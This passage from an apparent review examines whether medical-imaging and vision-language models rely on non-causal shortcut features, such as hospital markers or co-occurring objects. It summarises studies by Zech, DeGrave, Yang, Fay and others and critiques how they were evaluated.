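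*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions about pictures rely on which objects usually appear together. For example, skis usually appear with a person, so a model may miss the skis if an image generator replaces the person with a bear. The researchers edited 757 photographs to make 1,387 new versions, each with one object replaced by something that rarely appears with the other objects. They then asked nine models whether particular objects were in the picture.

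The table gives results for five of them, in per cent. The "remaining object" is one the edit was supposed to leave alone, like the skis. The "absent object" is in neither picture but often appears with the removed object.

| Model | Remaining object found: original | Remaining object found: edited | Absent object correctly denied: original | Absent object correctly denied: edited | New object missed |
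|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 | 68.2 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 27.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 | 85.6 | 75.2 | 85.4 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 6.8 |

All nine models found the remaining object less often after the edit, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. This fits the idea that they use co-occurring objects as cues. Kimi-VL also wrongly reported absent objects much less often once the objects that usually appear with them had been removed.

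Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, citing Qwen2.5-VL, which missed 27.3% of the new objects. This is weak evidence that the model relies on context, because it also missed 30% of the remaining objects in the original photographs, where nothing was out of place. It seems to answer "no" readily, which would also explain why it was so rarely wrong about absent objects.

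The benchmark covers objects that appear together, so it doesn't directly test reliance on scenery such as rocks or reeds. None of the nine models is from 2026.

The edits could have caused some of the lost accuracy. The generator redraws an area somewhat larger than the replaced object, so it can damage nearby objects such as the skis. Xu and colleagues removed poor images by hand and checked that the new objects were recognisable, but they report no control in which the generator replaces a person with another person. If the models missed the skis as often in such a control, the redrawing would be the cause rather than the bear.

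## Tests at hospitals the model has not seen

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested hospitals as a more realistic test than coloured digits or cartoons. Researchers can train a network to find pneumonia at one hospital and test it at another, where the disease looks much the same but the scanners, image markers and patients differ. If its AUC is lower there, the network may have relied on features peculiar to the first hospital. Two early studies found large drops in AUC at new hospitals.

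### Pneumonia networks that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the pneumonia classifier with the metal token that Geirhos and colleagues describe. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital, and from both. They tested each network on X-rays of new patients from these two hospitals and from a third source, in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%) images. The table gives AUCs.

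| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from the two and 0.815 at Indiana. The Indiana figure is higher than the network's AUC within either training hospital. The 0.931 is misleading because roughly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can rank these correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861.

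A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The researchers also divided its map of each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token would therefore probably not hide the hospital. However, each region in a deep network also draws on the pixels around it, so the clue may cover less of the image than those 36 regions do.

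Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted brightness. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

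Zech and colleagues varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates to test whether the difference in rates caused the problem. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
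| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates diverged, the pooled AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell. The pooled rise is much larger than chance would explain. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its images show pneumonia and each AUC there has a margin of error of about 0.09.

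### COVID-19 networks and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources was then perfectly correlated with the diagnosis, as when every bird of species A sits on rocks.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first data set combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, which they expected to be safer, used positive and negative X-rays from one region of Spain. They trained models on each data set and tested them on both.

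The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their performance above the chance level of 0.5. Collecting all the images in one region had not solved the problem. The drop could also have occurred because X-rays chosen for publication show the disease unusually clearly. To test this, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

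Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image edges and the markers that show left and right. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. In the negative image, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so the probability went from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 trials. In the positive image, the probability stayed above 98% after the swap, so other features were enough to maintain the diagnosis.

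Some non-causal features carry over to other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. If such features are associated with COVID-19 in both data sets, they raise the external AUC too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC these shared features explain.

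### Four levels of evidence

Tests of whether a network relies on non-causal features differ in what they change between training and testing.

| Test | What changes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially reversed correlation | The link between the label and a feature that the researchers choose | Features they did not choose |
| Held-out site | The site, within one project or collection | Features that all its sites share |
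| External data set | The hospital, patients, equipment and often the labelling rules | Features that go with the disease in both data sets |
| Prospective use | Also the date, and which patients doctors send for a scan | Other hospitals and later changes |

Viviano and colleagues reversed the correlation by switching which hospital supplied most of the images of enlarged hearts. The four-site retinal test of Proactive Pseudo-Intervention used held-out sites, and Zech and colleagues used images from Indiana as an external data set. In a prospective test, researchers freeze the network before running it on new patients as they arrive.

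The tests lower in the table are closer to ordinary medical use, but their results are harder to explain. If accuracy drops sharply after researchers reverse one correlation, they know which feature was responsible. At an outside hospital, several things change at once. For example, all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of those from Mount Sinai came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled positive for pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

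External tests are also easier when researchers can train on labels from the outside hospital, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with the mammograms from Vietnam.

### Correcting for age, sex and race

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive external test of methods against non-causal features, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Four of the five authors also wrote *Change is Hard*. The team trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or an X-ray with no finding. The non-causal features were the patient's age, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race.

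To measure how strongly a network encodes age, for example, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the patient's age group from the network's representations. Ordinarily trained networks strongly encoded all the patient features. But a network can encode a feature without using it for its diagnosis, so the researchers also measured differences in the network's errors.

For each disease, the researchers compared the share of ill patients that the network missed in two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between these shares, so it is 20 points if the network misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 10% in the other. For "no finding", they compared the share of ill patients the network wrongly declared healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 points in some tasks. Networks that encoded a feature more strongly also tended to have larger gaps,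 with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples they report. This fits the idea that the networks use these features, but other differences between the networks could affect both measures.

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with GroupDRO and four other methods. ReSample trains the network more often on images from underrepresented groups. DANN trains a second network to recognise the group from the representation, while the main network learns to prevent this. CDANN does the same but takes the disease label into account. The fourth method averages the network's weights over the course of training and does not target any particular feature.

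The corrections worked on new patients from Boston. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar AUC. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk are ill. It can miss the same share of ill patients in two groups and still overstate the risk in one of them.

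### What carried over to other hospitals

The researchers then tested the networks, without retraining them, on five collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante and Hanoi. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too.

Fairness did not carry over as reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and patient feature, the researchers checked whether networks with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lung with patients grouped by age. For pneumothorax with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three. Networks with the best balance of AUC and fairness in Boston often did not have the best balance at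 other hospitals.

A network that is fair at the hospital where it was trained can be unfair at another. Yang and colleagues describe an ordinary network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, the shares of ill women and ill men it misclassified as healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the share was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Correcting the network at Stanford could hardly have prevented this, because it had almost no gap to correct.

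DANN had the smallest average gap at outside hospitals. The best way to choose a network was to take those with an acceptable AUC in Boston and pick the ones that encoded the least about the patient's group. These had smaller gaps elsewhere than the networks with the smallest gap in Boston. One plausible reason is that a network that uses age can still have equal error rates in Boston if its errors happen to balance for the patients there. A network that doesn't encode age doesn't depend on this balance, which may not hold for patients at other hospitals.

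This rule is practical because it needs no images from the new hospital, unlike the selection rule that made invariant risk minimisation look good on coloured digits. But it needs group labels at the training hospital, and someone has to decide whether the features are non-causal. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a direct cause of breast cancer risk, for example, so removing information about sex from a network for that disease could do harm.

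The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The researchers report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the comparison of DANN with ordinary training, but they had only 42 combinations of data set, task and patient feature. With two sets of 42 values, the rank test they name cannot give an exact p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every DANN value is smaller than every value from ordinary training. They seem to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the 42 results. Drawing more resamples would lower the p-value further without adding evidence from another hospital.

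The 42 combinations also overlap. Stanford's collection supplies 16 of them, including all 8 that involve race, which no other outside collection records. The result for DANN therefore needs confirmation at more hospitals. The main negative finding, that fairness at one hospital doesn't guarantee fairness at another, is firmer because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show it.

### A recent method without an outside test

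*MIMM-X*, by Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), shows how a newer method with causal aims can lack this kind of test. It divides the representation into one part for the diagnosis, f_y, and one for each known non-causal feature, which together make up f_Z. The loss is

$$L = \gamma_0 L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i L_i + \lambda\, I(f_y, f_Z)$$

L₀ is the loss for the diagnosis, and each Lᵢ is the loss for predicting one non-causal feature from its own part. I is an estimate of the mutual information between f_y and f_Z. Lowering I removes information from f_y that would help predict the other parts. The weights γ change during training so that easy tasks, such as recognising sex, don't interfere with learning the diagnosis.

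In the first experiment, the task was to distinguish younger from older people using brain scans, and sex and the source of the scan were correlated with age group. In the second, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, with sex and age as the non-causal features. The third was similar, but the researchers strengthened only the link with sex. They tested each network on images with the same link as in training, the reverse link and no link. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

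| Task | Training | Same link | Reversed link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Without the penalty | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 |
| Brain scans | Rebalanced data | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
| Brain scans | MIMM-X | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| Chest X-rays, sex and age linked | Without the penalty | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Chest X-rays, sex and age linked | Rebalanced data | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Chest X-rays, sex and age linked | MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
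| Chest X-rays, only sex linked | Without the penalty | 85.4 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| Chest X-rays, only sex linked | Rebalanced data | 74.2 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Chest X-rays, only sex linked | MIMM-X | 81.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

MIMM-X made the networks much less dependent on the chosen features. But rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often, scored within one point of MIMM-X whenever the link was reversed. On the brain scans, the difference was 0.9 points, or about five people. On scans with no link, rebalancing was ahead by 4.7 points, or about 83 of 1,760 people.

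Fay and colleagues point out that MIMM-X had the smallest drop on the brain scans when the link was reversed, 1.4 points against 9.9 for rebalancing. This is mostly because MIMM-X was already 7.6 points behind on scans with the usual link. They also object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set and requires knowing the non-causal features. The first objection is fair, but MIMM-X also requires someone to name these features in advance.

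None of the three experiments tests the model on a hospital left out of training. The brain scans come from a German and a British study, and both studies appear in the training and test sets. All the X-rays come from Stanford. The results show that MIMM-X can suppress features its users have named, but not whether it helps at a hospital with a new scanner.

The survey by Abdelsamea and colleagues covers more than 82 studies and finds that most rely on measures such as AUC and accuracy, which don't directly test whether a network has learned causal features. According to the survey, the extent to which current networks learn such features is largely unverified.

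Simpler methods can also improve performance at outside hospitals. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that adding generated images to the training data raised one model's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the model stopped using a particular non-causal feature.

### Prospective and deployed use

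Researchers tested Proactive Pseudo-Intervention, ActDiff, SpurCon, CF-SimCLR, ScanGen and MIMM-X on existing images or tissue. None of the reported results come from a prospective test, so the methods' effect on the diagnosis of new patients is unknown.

Zech and colleagues warn that a network can pass an external test and still be of little use to doctors. The non-causal feature in SpurCon's X-ray experiment is the chest tube used to treat a pneumothorax. A network that recognises the condition by this tube may score well at every hospital, because hospitals everywhere treat patients with chest tubes.

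Performance can also change within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested an ordinary COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on patients from the set used for training, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on patients from the other, which continued until January 2022. The periods overlap, so time may not be the only cause of the drop.

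Little is known about the use of the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues criticised. Several hospitals had installed at least one such model, COVID-Net, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington. It was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

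A network approved by a regulator may not have passed an external test. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require one for clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a network's performance, overall and for each group of patients, after they start using it.
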